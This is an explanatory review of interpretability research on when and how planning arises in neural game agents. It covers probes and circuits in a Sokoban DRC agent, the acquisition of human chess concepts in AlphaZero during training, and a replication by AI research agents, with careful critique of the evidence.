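Nobody has tracked pacing through training, but Bush and colleagues tracked the routes that the network stores before the agent follows them, which are closer to planning itself. For every square of the board, their probes predict the side from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

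Bush and colleagues looked for plans square by square because whether a box can move depends on the squares beside it, and because the DRC's memory has a place for every square. A network could instead store its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They also tested for this by training probes on a whole layer of memory to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 parameters each, 64 times as many as a probe for one square, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

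### Why the labels depend on the agent

To label a square, the researchers let the agent finish the level and then look back at what it did. The label is therefore a function $C(x_t, (i,j), \theta)$ of the present board $x_t$, the square $(i,j)$ and the agent's weights $\theta$. (It also depends on earlier boards in the level, because they affect the network's memory.)

The correct label for a square depends on the agent's weights, because two agents can treat the same board differently. In the small corridor level shown at the start, a weak agent pushes the near box right, onto the target, so the correct label for the box's square is "right". For an agent that solves the level, it is "down". A probe that reads "right" from the weak agent's memory is therefore correct, even though the plan fails to solve the level. Probe scores measure how well the stored plan predicts the agent's behaviour,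 not how good the plan is.

### What the probes found in the finished agent

The basic probes read one square's memory after the last of the three ticks and apply the same 160 parameters at every square. Bush and colleagues trained these probes on 106,600 positions from 3,000 levels and tested them on 25,700 positions from 1,000 other levels. They also trained larger probes, with 1,440 parameters, on the 3 by 3 patch around each square. As a baseline, they gave both kinds of probe the raw board instead of the agent's memory.

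Averaging the scores that they publish for each label gives these macro F1 values:

| Question and input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square, 3 by 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push off the square, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push off the square, 3 by 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

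The one-square baseline is very weak. The raw board describes each square only by which of seven things is on it, so a linear probe can only give one answer for each of the seven. It answers "right" for some squares, presumably those with a box, and is correct 27% of the time. It answers "never" for almost all the others. The patch baseline is a fairer comparison, because the network's memory at one square already contains information from the surrounding squares. The one-square probes on that memory still beat the patch baseline by a wide margin.

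Enlarging the patch helps the baseline much more than it helps the probes on the memory, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square's position in memory. Bush and colleagues also tried simpler labels that record only whether the agent will visit a square again, or push a box off it again, without the direction. Scores rose only slightly, so most of what the probes read includes the direction.

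The probes predict box movements better than the agent's own movements. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans on the board, the box routes had few errors, but the agent's paths often had a few wrong arrows, mostly where it was walking without pushing a box. They suspect that the network plans the box routes first and fills in the walking afterwards. The agent's path may also be harder to predict because there are often several equally short ways to walk between two pushes.

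### How a plan grows, tick by tick

The level below is an invented example with one box, small enough to follow square by square.

```
########
#      #
#@$    #
#      #
#    . #
#      #
########
```

In one solution the player pushes the box right three times, walks around it, and pushes it down twice. Five squares then have a push direction. Suppose the network starts a route at the box and another at the target, and extends each by one square per tick. A probe for pushes would read:

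| Square | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box's square | right | right | right |
| One to the right of it | never | right | right |
| Two to the right of it | never | never | right |
| The corner, where the route turns | never | down | down |
| The square above the target | down | down | down |
| The target | never | never | never |

The two pieces of the route meet at the third tick, whereas a route that grew from one end only would need five. The map of the agent's own steps includes two more squares, because the player has to walk up and around the corner before it can push down. The three squares that get their direction later start with the label "never", the same as the target, so the probe can't distinguish a square that the plan has not reached yet from one that the plan leaves out.

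Bush and colleagues saw this kind of growth in levels they built by hand. In one, a route grew backwards from the lower-right target between the first and fifth ticks until it reached a box. In others, a route grew forwards from a box until it joined a piece that had grown back from a target. Several routes often grew during the same tick, which is possible because the network applies its filters to the whole board at once. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues later found, in their own DRC, weights that extend routes in both directions.

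The network also revises its plans as it extends them. In one level, its plan during the first three ticks sent two boxes to the same target, which was the only one the upper-left box could reach. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the network changed the plan for the lower-left box to a different target. The agent moves after every third tick, so it had already acted once on the faulty plan. In another level, the first plan pushed a box down into a corridor, which would have stopped the agent from getting behind the box for the next push. Over later ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route.

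Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The maps show that the plan changed after the conflict arose, but not what computation changed it. A simple rule by which two routes to one target weaken each other could produce the same maps.

The researchers also altered levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan switched to another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. These are selected examples on hand-built levels, so they can't show how often the agent revises a plan.

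A measurement over 1,000 ordinary levels is better evidence that plans improve with computation. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gives the network 15 ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. In all three layers, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behaviour better with more ticks. Bush argues in *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, his summary of the research, that an agent that only looked up remembered moves would have no particular reason to show this improvement.

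Part of the improvement may have simpler causes. One is the warm-up effect, because the network needs the early ticks to process the board. The probes were also built from memory states at the end of a step, after the third tick, so they may work poorly on the first tick's state. Measuring the gain from the third tick to the fifteenth would avoid this mismatch. Neither cause explains why the plans in the hand-built levels lengthen square by square.

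### AI agents repeat part of the analysis

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) reports a check on these findings. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans and how the plans guide behaviour. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Six agents were active at a time, built on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents had no access to the web or to the paper by Bush and colleagues.

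Du and Chung had divided that paper's main findings into 11 items before the runs began. Averaged over three runs, the agents' reports recovered 8.33 of them, or 75.8%:

| Kind of finding | Items | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probes can read future moves from the memory | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans grow and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Changing the stored plan changes behaviour | 3 | 60.5% |

The research agents did not recover the finding that plans grow from both ends. This is only weak evidence against the finding, because the agents chose their own experiments and may not have run the right ones. Other automated research systems, given the same question and materials, recovered between 6% and 19% of the items. Du and Chung attribute these low rates partly to unsuitable choices of what to probe for, which also hampered the later steps. Such choices are easy to make, as Bush and colleagues'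 failed attempt to decode a list of moves shows.

The result isn't a fully independent replication. Chung is also an author of the original paper. That paper came out in April 2025, and some of the AI models have later training data, so Du and Chung can't rule out that the models had already learned the findings. They point out that the weaker systems used the same families of models, and that an item counted only if the report backed it with experimental evidence. An AI model did the grading, but when an author of the original paper graded six reports without knowing which system wrote them, the author and the model agreed on 64 of 66 judgements.

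None of the 11 items concerns training. The work used agents with a single trained checkpoint, so it supports the claim that plans can be read from a trained network, but it doesn't show when during training they become readable.

### Fifty checkpoints

Bush and colleagues addressed that with their 50 checkpoints, which cover the first fifth of the agent's training. At each checkpoint, they ran the agent on 1,000 levels to collect data for new one-square probes and on 500 more to test the probes.

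The probe scores rise mostly early in this period, for both questions and in all three layers. At 50 million steps they are still somewhat below the finished agent's scores, so the stored plans became a little easier to read during the remaining 200 million steps. Bush and colleagues probed no checkpoints in between, so this later improvement could have been gradual or sudden.

They then repeated the 15-tick measurement at every checkpoint, recording how much the macro F1 rose between the first tick and the fifteenth. The agent's ability to improve its plan during a pause also appears early in training. This is stronger evidence of planning than the probe scores, since a network could store a fixed guess about its future moves and never revise it.

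Finally, Bush and colleagues compared both measures with the number of extra medium levels the agent solved at each checkpoint when given five thinking steps. The agent gained more levels at checkpoints with higher probe scores and at checkpoints where the plan improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks, and both correlations were strong. They conclude that the agent reliably benefits from extra time only once its stored plans are sufficiently well formed.

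### How much the shared timing supports

Two results make the planning explanation more credible. The agent's gain from thinking steps did not appear long before the probes could read any plan. If it had, something other than these plans must have produced it. The probes also scored lower on the memory of a barely trained network. Equally high scores would have meant that the probes might be picking up a side effect of the architecture.

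But the correlation is weak evidence. Almost everything about the agent improves during the first 50 million steps, and any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate. For example, the curves $1 - e^{-t/5}$ and $1 - e^{-t/15}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps in millions, are unrelated, but they have a correlation of 0.90 when measured at 50 checkpoints, one per million steps. The first reaches 90% of its ceiling at about 12 million steps and the second at about 35 million. Two abilities can therefore correlate strongly even if one develops more than 20 million steps after the other and there is no causal connection between them.

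The 50 points also come from a single training run, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network. Comparing several runs that learned at different speeds would be more informative. If the benefit from thinking appeared late in exactly the runs where readable plans appeared late, general improvement would be a less likely explanation, especially if the runs solved similar shares of ordinary levels at that point.

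How Bush and colleagues count extra levels may add to the problem. They describe the measure in one place as the number of additional levels solved, and in another as the number of levels that the agent fails by default but solves with thinking steps. The second definition leaves out levels that the agent solves by default but fails with thinking steps. An agent that plays partly by luck would gain some levels and lose others after any disturbance, so counting only the gains could make an early checkpoint appear to benefit from thinking.

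The benefit of extra thinking time can also be expected to appear later than the plans. A small improvement in a plan raises a probe's score immediately, but one wrong push can lose a level. For several million training steps, an agent could therefore form better plans during a pause and still fail nearly all medium levels. So even if the plans became readable before the agent benefited from thinking, it might already have been planning.

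Retraining the probes is necessary, but it makes scores harder to compare across checkpoints, because each checkpoint's probes are tested on predicting that checkpoint's own behaviour. An early agent moves partly at random, so its path can't be predicted perfectly, even with full knowledge of its weights. If it turns left at a junction 60% of the time and right otherwise, the best possible prediction is wrong in 40% of cases. As the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent, scores can rise even if the network stores no more of the plan than before.

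The mix of positions in the data also changes between checkpoints. The finished agent's data contain about 36 positions per level. An agent that fails a level keeps going until the time limit, which is at least 115 steps, so failed levels make up a large share of an early checkpoint's data. If the agent spends those steps stuck in a corner, most squares get the label "never", and its few movements may be easy to predict. This could raise or lower early scores.

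It would also help to run each checkpoint many times from the same position and measure how much its behaviour varies, since this variation limits how accurately any probe can predict it. Another useful test is to apply the probes trained on one checkpoint to later checkpoints without retraining them. If they keep working from, say, 20 million steps onwards, the network has settled on a way of storing plans by then. Retraining the probes at each checkpoint would not show this, because retrained probes can score equally well before and after the network completely changes how it stores plans.

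These problems affect the gain between the first and fifteenth ticks less, because both measurements come from the same agent on the same levels. The gain still depends on how predictable the agent is, because a plan can't predict behaviour that is mostly random.

Bush and colleagues showed that adding probe directions to the memory can steer the finished agent. They did not repeat this at the earlier checkpoints, so they did not test whether the early plans already guided the agent's moves.

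The researchers also did not measure when forward and backward planning each emerged. Each checkpoint's score covers the whole board, so a network that could only extend routes forwards from boxes might score the same as one that could only extend them backwards from targets. The examples of routes growing from both ends, and of plans changing after a conflict, all come from the finished agent. One direction could have appeared first, or routes could have grown from both ends for millions of training steps before the network began to correct them. The saved checkpoints would be enough to find out. On levels with one long route, researchers could record the tick at which each square first gets its correct direction and see whether squares near the box or near the target fill in first at each stage of training.

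## When human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero during training

Bush and colleagues probed for their Sokoban agent's future moves, but in chess, researchers have mostly probed for facts about the position, such as whether a player has two bishops or faces a threat of checkmate. These facts don't depend on what the network does next, so the labels stay the same throughout training, which makes scores from different checkpoints easier to compare. However, researchers can't use these labels to find out what the network plans to do.

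In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, traced about 200 human concepts through AlphaZero's training. Their revised journal version (2022), which has the same title, changes some of the timings.

AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers, each a small block of convolutions, before it outputs a policy and a value. It trained for a million steps. Each step is one update of the weights on 4,096 positions, so these steps aren't comparable with the environment steps used for Sokoban. AlphaZero generates its training games by playing itself with search, but the researchers probed the network without search.

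### The concepts and the probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose hand-written evaluation adds up scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features. Material is the total value of the pieces, and mobility depends on how many squares they attack. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including pins, forks, passed pawns and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

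For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer and at many checkpoints. A layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised probes that used many of them. For a concept with numerical values $c_n$, the probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\right),$$

where $z_n$ holds the layer's activations for position $n$. The penalty drives most of the weights in $w$ to zero. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, and the researchers tested them on separate positions. The score is $r^2$, the share of the variation in the concept that the probe predicts. For yes-or-no concepts, it is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

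Each concept's scores are plotted by layer and training step. Layer zero is the raw board and step zero is the untrained network, so each plot includes two baselines. A score above both must reflect something the network learned to compute.

### When concepts become readable

In many of the maps, scores stay low at every layer until about 32,000 steps, or 3.2% of training. After that, they rise quickly over the first several layers and usually level off by the tenth.

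Stockfish's total score for a position combines all its other evaluation features. Early in training, probes can barely predict this score from AlphaZero's activations, and their predictions start to improve substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards reach an $r^2$ above 0.75, and the $r^2$ values level off at about 128,000 steps.

These dates are approximate. For concepts, McGrath and colleagues mostly quote steps that double each time (16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000), so a change dated to 32,000 steps could have started thousands of steps earlier or later. The levelling-off may also be due to a change in the learning rate, which scales each weight update. The researchers cut it to a tenth of its value after 100,000 steps, which would cause some slowing by itself. The rise at about 32,000 steps doesn't coincide with any such cut.

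Not every concept follows the pattern. The number of pieces each player has is readable everywhere, even from the raw board, while the difference in material between the players becomes readable only with training, and more so in deeper layers. Some concepts never become very readable, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their penalty is partly responsible, because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece and a probe may need many activations to track them.

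In a well-trained network, a linear probe predicts three of Stockfish's scores best from an early layer, and its accuracy drops sharply in later layers. The three scores are threats, material and imbalance, which compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. For material, the drop appears after about 100,000 training steps. The network may use this information in the early layers and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

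A third possibility is that the network's assessment has moved away from Stockfish's. The journal version reports that, as AlphaZero gets stronger, its representation of threats first becomes more correlated with Stockfish's score and later less so. A probe's score can therefore fall while AlphaZero's play improves.

### Which concepts affect the network's evaluation

Because a readable concept may still go unused, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value output, $v$, from the concepts themselves. They fitted

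$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w^\top c + b\right)$$

separately at each checkpoint, where $c$ contains Stockfish's scores for material, space, king safety, threats, mobility and imbalance. They divided each score by its standard deviation so that the weights would be comparable.

In an untrained network, none of the concepts' weights differs significantly from zero. In the journal version, the weights for material and space become significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from 32,000 steps onwards, when these concepts also become much easier to read from the activations. Imbalance gains a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon loses it.

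The preprint gives later dates, with material coming into use at 16,000 steps and space emerging late with a small weight. The two versions are compatible if the preprint's dates mark when a weight becomes large and the journal version's dates mark when it becomes detectable. In both, most of the learning about material happens between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the relative values of the pieces approached those human players use (about five pawns for a rook and nine for a queen) after 128,000 steps.

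Material may come first because an extra queen often decides a game between weak players, while an exposed king matters only if the opponent knows how to attack it. The regression can't test this explanation. It also can't fully separate the concepts. A player who has lost several pieces usually has less mobility and a weaker defence too, so some of the weight on material may reflect those factors.

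### Openings and games between checkpoints

The policy's opening moves change soon after it learns the value of the pieces. White has 20 possible first moves, and for the first 25,000 steps the policy gives them roughly equal probability. It then adopts the two most popular human choices, moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, within about 30,000 steps. The king's pawn move becomes established in a window of 10,000 steps.

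Black's replies to that move change over the same period. Four common replies together start with 20% of the probability, as expected by chance, and their share grows to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The policy refines its openings slowly over the rest of training.

McGrath and colleagues measured how varied AlphaZero's first move is by its entropy, which is $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits when all 20 moves are equally likely. By the end of training, the entropy has fallen to an average of 2.86 bits. In recorded human play, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everyone opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

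The researchers hypothesise that the network must learn something about material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. The order of events fits this, but the exact timing depends on their training settings. They replaced the network that plays the training games with the latest copy every 1,000 steps, and they expect a different interval would shift when the change starts.

Kramnik studied games between successive checkpoints before seeing any of the other results:

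| Checkpoints compared | Later checkpoint's results | Kramnik's main observation |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | 100 wins | The earlier one misjudges material in complex positions and loses pieces in exchanges |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later one understands king safety better and makes sounder long-term sacrifices |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later one judges much better which attacks will succeed |

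The last row reproduces the published figures, but at least one must be wrong, because they add up to 80 games and each match had 100.

Kramnik also thought that tactical skill, such as finding a short sequence of moves that wins a piece, came before positional skill, which involves longer-term advantages. To test this, the researchers played 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones for each pair of checkpoints. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo rating points in tactical openings and 343 in quieter ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123.

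McGrath and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and it is quite weak. If positional skill were catching up later, the gap between the two gains should have narrowed or reversed in the second interval, but it grew slightly, from 22 points to 29. Quiet openings also led to more draws, which can make two players look more evenly matched than they are.

AlphaZero also plays these games with its search running. As the policy concentrates on fewer moves, the search can look further ahead in the same time. Its tactics could therefore improve through deeper search, without any look-ahead inside the network.

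### How consistent the runs were

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found very similar maps. The value regression covers three runs. The order in which concepts appear therefore seems fairly stable, at least for networks with the same design and training settings.

The training runs were less consistent in their choice of individual moves. One example is Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Two of four runs ended with about 90% of the probability on a knight move (the Berlin defence), and the other two put 86% and 89% on a pawn move. Human experts consider these replies about equally good, so the training signal may have done little to favour either one.

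### Concepts that need a move of foresight

Most of the concepts describe the present board, but a few depend on what could happen next:

| Concept | What the label records | How readability changes with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Whether an enemy piece attacks the king now | Rises over the early layers |
| Queen capture | Whether the player can take the opponent's queen | Rises over the early layers |
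| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the player passed | Rises throughout the network |

A mate threat is the most demanding of these concepts because its label depends on an opponent's move and on whether any reply would save the king.

Training time doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of concept. McGrath and colleagues describe the same turning point, at about 32,000 steps, for many of the concepts they illustrate, which include a pinned pawn as well as queen captures and mate threats. Simple facts about the board don't always come first. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the map for having two bishops is clearest very late in training, although this fact is obvious at a glance.

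The concepts are easier to tell apart by their depth in the network. Mate threats continue to become more readable in deeper layers after simpler concepts have levelled off, which suggests that the network computes them from the results of earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues also split the trained network's activations into recurring patterns. One pattern in the first layer marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extend these moves across the board. Another, in the third layer, shows how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square.

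They found another sign of foresight in the errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score. Among 30,000 test positions, they examined the 0.05% with the largest errors, or about 15. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position too highly, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a pending capture because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating the result. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

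McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network performs at least one move of look-ahead. But a pattern detector could produce the same probe scores. For example, a rook often gives checkmate along the back row when the king is trapped behind its own pawns. A network could learn that this arrangement is dangerous without representing the rook's move or the king's lack of replies. The gradual improvement in probe scores over many layers doesn't rule this out, because small filters need several layers to connect a distant rook with the king. Testing the probe on mates that look unlike any in the training games would be more informative.

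None of the probes tests for a plan of several moves. The closest labels record whether the next move was a capture on a given square, but that move is the human player's, not the network's. The timeline therefore can't show whether longer look-ahead appeared at 32,000 steps, later or never. Cruz found that Leela's network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that result comes from a fully trained network.

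### Using AlphaZero's history to find unfamiliar concepts

The maps mostly level off by 128,000 steps, with almost 90% of training still to come. Anything useful the network learns after that may not be on a list of human concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to look for concepts outside such a list. Their journal version (2025) updates some of the results.

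They began with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, and kept only positions in which the two policies disagreed about the best move. This focused the search on knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line that it rejected. They then looked for a vector $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

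$$v^\top z_t^{+} \geq v^\top z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \leq T,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations at the $t$-th position of the chosen and rejected lines. The vector represents something that the chosen line has more of at every step, such as active pieces. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

They used the training history again to check whether each candidate concept was teachable. For each one, they picked the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained this "student" on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples they report, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought the student to a level that ordinary self-play training would have needed between 10,000 and 250,000 steps to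 reach.

An early network could quickly learn some concepts that normally appear late in training when given suitable examples, so it was already capable of representing them. They may have appeared late because self-play produced few useful examples until then.

To find concepts that humans lack, the researchers kept only those they could reconstruct better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games. This removed a further 27.1%. In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board.

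Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, solved a combined 13 of 52 puzzles based on these concepts before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

These concepts involve sequences of moves, but they aren't evidence that the network plans several moves ahead in one forward pass. The search generates the future positions and feeds them to the network one at a time. The vector describes how good and bad lines differ when the network processes those positions, not what the network represents about them beforehand.

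### Timelines from other networks

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent uses the concepts it represents, which the chess timeline does not test. They studied 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent trained on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One concept was the bridge, two pieces that a player can always connect because there are two ways to do it. They built boards on which the agent wins if it uses the concept and loses otherwise.

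The agent passed these tests at earlier checkpoints when it used search than when it used its policy alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts first and the network learns them later. If chess works the same way, games between checkpoints could show a skill before the network itself has it. The policy's score for the correct move also began to rise, relative to other moves, well before the policy reliably chose that move. A test that counts only correct moves would have missed this earlier, more gradual change. For the bridge, a usable skill formed about 60% of the way through training.

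Recent work on chess networks has added little about when foresight develops. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a network through training, but it tracks how the network learns the rules. The network first learns to move its own pieces, then to find one legal move, and finally to identify all legal moves. Most of this change happens early in training.

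Other studies compare layers or skill settings in networks that have finished training. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about equally accurate at all 11 skill settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, even though the network imitates weaker players at the lower settings. A high probe score is therefore little evidence of how well a network uses what it represents.

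## When the planning circuit forms in a Sokoban agent's weights

A probe can show when a network starts to store a plan, but not when it acquires the connections that build one. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for those connections in the weights of their DRC(3,3), first in the finished network and then at checkpoints from its training. They followed only part of the circuit through training, so this section describes the finished circuit first.

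### Channels that each hold one direction

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found 38 that each represent one direction of movement, 20 for the boxes and 18 for the agent. They call these path channels. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Another 29 channels mix several directions, 8 mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

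To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the present board together with the moves that the agent went on to make. They then repeated this with the board alone:

| Channels | Correlation using board and future moves | Correlation using board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent movement | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Several directions combined | 0.48 | 0.23 |
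| Targets | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Future moves add a lot for the path channels and almost nothing for the target channels, as the labels imply.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. With both kinds, the network can plan two different pushes from the same square. In the small corridor level shown at the start, the agent pushes the near box down on move 3 and right from the same square on move 17. The probes' labels can show only the first of these pushes, but a DRC could hold "down" in a short-term channel and "right" in a long-term one. Taufeeque and colleagues show a case where the network transfers the later push from a long-term channel to a short-term one after the agent makes the earlier push.

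### How a route grows

One channel influences another through a kernel, a 3 by 3 grid of weights. The centre weight acts on the same square, and the other eight act on its neighbours. Let $R(x,y)$ and $D(x,y)$ be the activations of a "box right" and a "box down" channel at column $x$ and row $y$, counting rows from the top. Leaving out the LSTM's gates and the fact that each direction has several channels, the update that Taufeeque and colleagues describe works roughly like this:

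$$R'(x,y) = \underbrace{p\,R(x,y)}_{\text{persistence}} + \underbrace{a\,R(x-1,y)}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{b\,R(x+1,y)}_{\text{backward}} + \underbrace{c\,[D(x,y-1)+D(x+1,y)]}_{\text{turns}} - \underbrace{w\,D(x,y)}_{\text{competition}} - \underbrace{s(x,y)}_{\text{obstacles}}$$

The forward term continues a route in the direction of the push. If a box will move right from one square, then by default it will also move right from the next. The backward term fills in how a box could have reached a square where the route already goes right. The turn terms join stretches in different directions, such as right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights behind these terms plan extension kernels, and regard them as a learned model of how pushes change the board. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn a route only when it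 can't extend it in a straight line.

Routes start from the filters that process the picture of the board, which cover several squares in every direction. These filters activate squares ahead of a box or the agent in the channel's direction. Near a target, they activate squares on the opposite side, since a box that reaches the target by moving right must come from the left.

In the one-box level used earlier to illustrate tick-by-tick growth, "right" spreading from the box and "down" spreading from the target would meet at the corner. Without the competition term, "right" would then keep spreading towards the wall, so the network needs that term even on a level with one sensible route.

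The obstacle term stops routes from running through walls or past targets. It comes from the picture of the board and from the channels that mark targets. Without it, a finished route would keep extending into the next square.

Each layer can extend a route by only one square per pass. On a 20 by 20 board, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps, or about two squares per step from each end.

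### Dead ends and competing routes

The same weights that extend a route can erase it. Suppose $b = 0.5$ and the last square of a route has an activation of 0.8. The backward term then adds 0.4 to the square before it. If a wall pushes the last square's activation down to −0.8, the term subtracts 0.4 instead. The negative value travels back along the route square by square until another route has room to grow. In the researchers' example, the network takes several steps to prune a three-stretch route that runs into a wall.

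The DRC weakens a failed route from its end, and whatever alternative the extension kernels can build takes its place. This serves the same purpose as backtracking in a conventional search, although a conventional program usually keeps a record of the choices it has yet to try and the DRC does not.

The competition term resolves conflicts between possible routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, and each strengthens itself, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels don't take part, so the network can keep a later plan for a square without disturbing the current one.

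To show this, they built a level with two equally good routes. One goes down then right and the other goes right then down, so they start with different pushes. The numbers below are invented, with $p = 1.5$, $w = 0.5$, the neighbouring squares ignored, and every activation kept between 0 and 1.

| Tick | "Down", with competition | "Right", with competition | "Down", without | "Right", without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
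| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With competition, the gap between the two doubles at every tick. In the real network, both routes also began with similar activations, and "down" took over within about two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active, as in the last two columns.

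Once a box has a route, the agent-movement channels copy that route, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Their own extension kernels find a path from the agent to the box. A few other channels pick out the agent's next move and spread it over the whole board, where the output layers read it. The agent therefore plans the box routes before its own path, as Bush and colleagues suspected their agent did.

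### Does the DRC search?

The separate forward and backward terms support half of Bush and colleagues' comparison with a bidirectional search. But a search also has to compare alternatives, and the accounts differ on this point.

In their earlier paper on this network, Taufeeque and colleagues first wrote that its behaviour strongly suggested search, but in a later version they concluded, with low confidence, that it does no explicit search. They had found that the network's plan could change, but they had never observed two plans at once or found anything that could be used to choose between plans, such as a value for each. To look for such values, they trained probes to predict the network's value output from single squares. The probes explained between 41% and 79% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer, but the researchers saw no sign that the probes were detecting the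 values of different routes.

The level with two equal routes provides the first missing piece, because both routes are active together before only one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues now propose that activation strength provides the second by acting as a value function, since the extension kernels pass support and opposition along a route and the competition keeps the strongest. In their conference slides, they more cautiously call it "sort of a value function".

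The caution seems right to me, because in one experiment the stronger route was the worse one. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a higher activation, even though the six extra pushes alone would lose the agent 0.6 points in step penalties. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short and kept the shorter one at two, the network chose the shorter one. So a route's strength reflects how soon and how firmly it connects to the target, and isn't an estimate of reward.

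The network's actual value output probably doesn't compare routes either. In the earlier paper, a probe that received only each channel's average over the board, and so had no information about where anything was, could explain 95% to 99.5% of the variation in that output. The later paper suggests that the network counts active squares in its path channels, which would make sense because a longer plan means more step penalties to come.

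The DRC meets part of the strict definition of search, because it generates alternative routes for a box and picks one. Its evaluation of these routes is limited, and seems to check mainly whether a route connects and whether anything blocks it. No one has shown that it compares different orders for moving the four boxes, although the order often determines whether an attempt at a level succeeds. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. They also found that moving the agent or changing an obstacle slightly can alter the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

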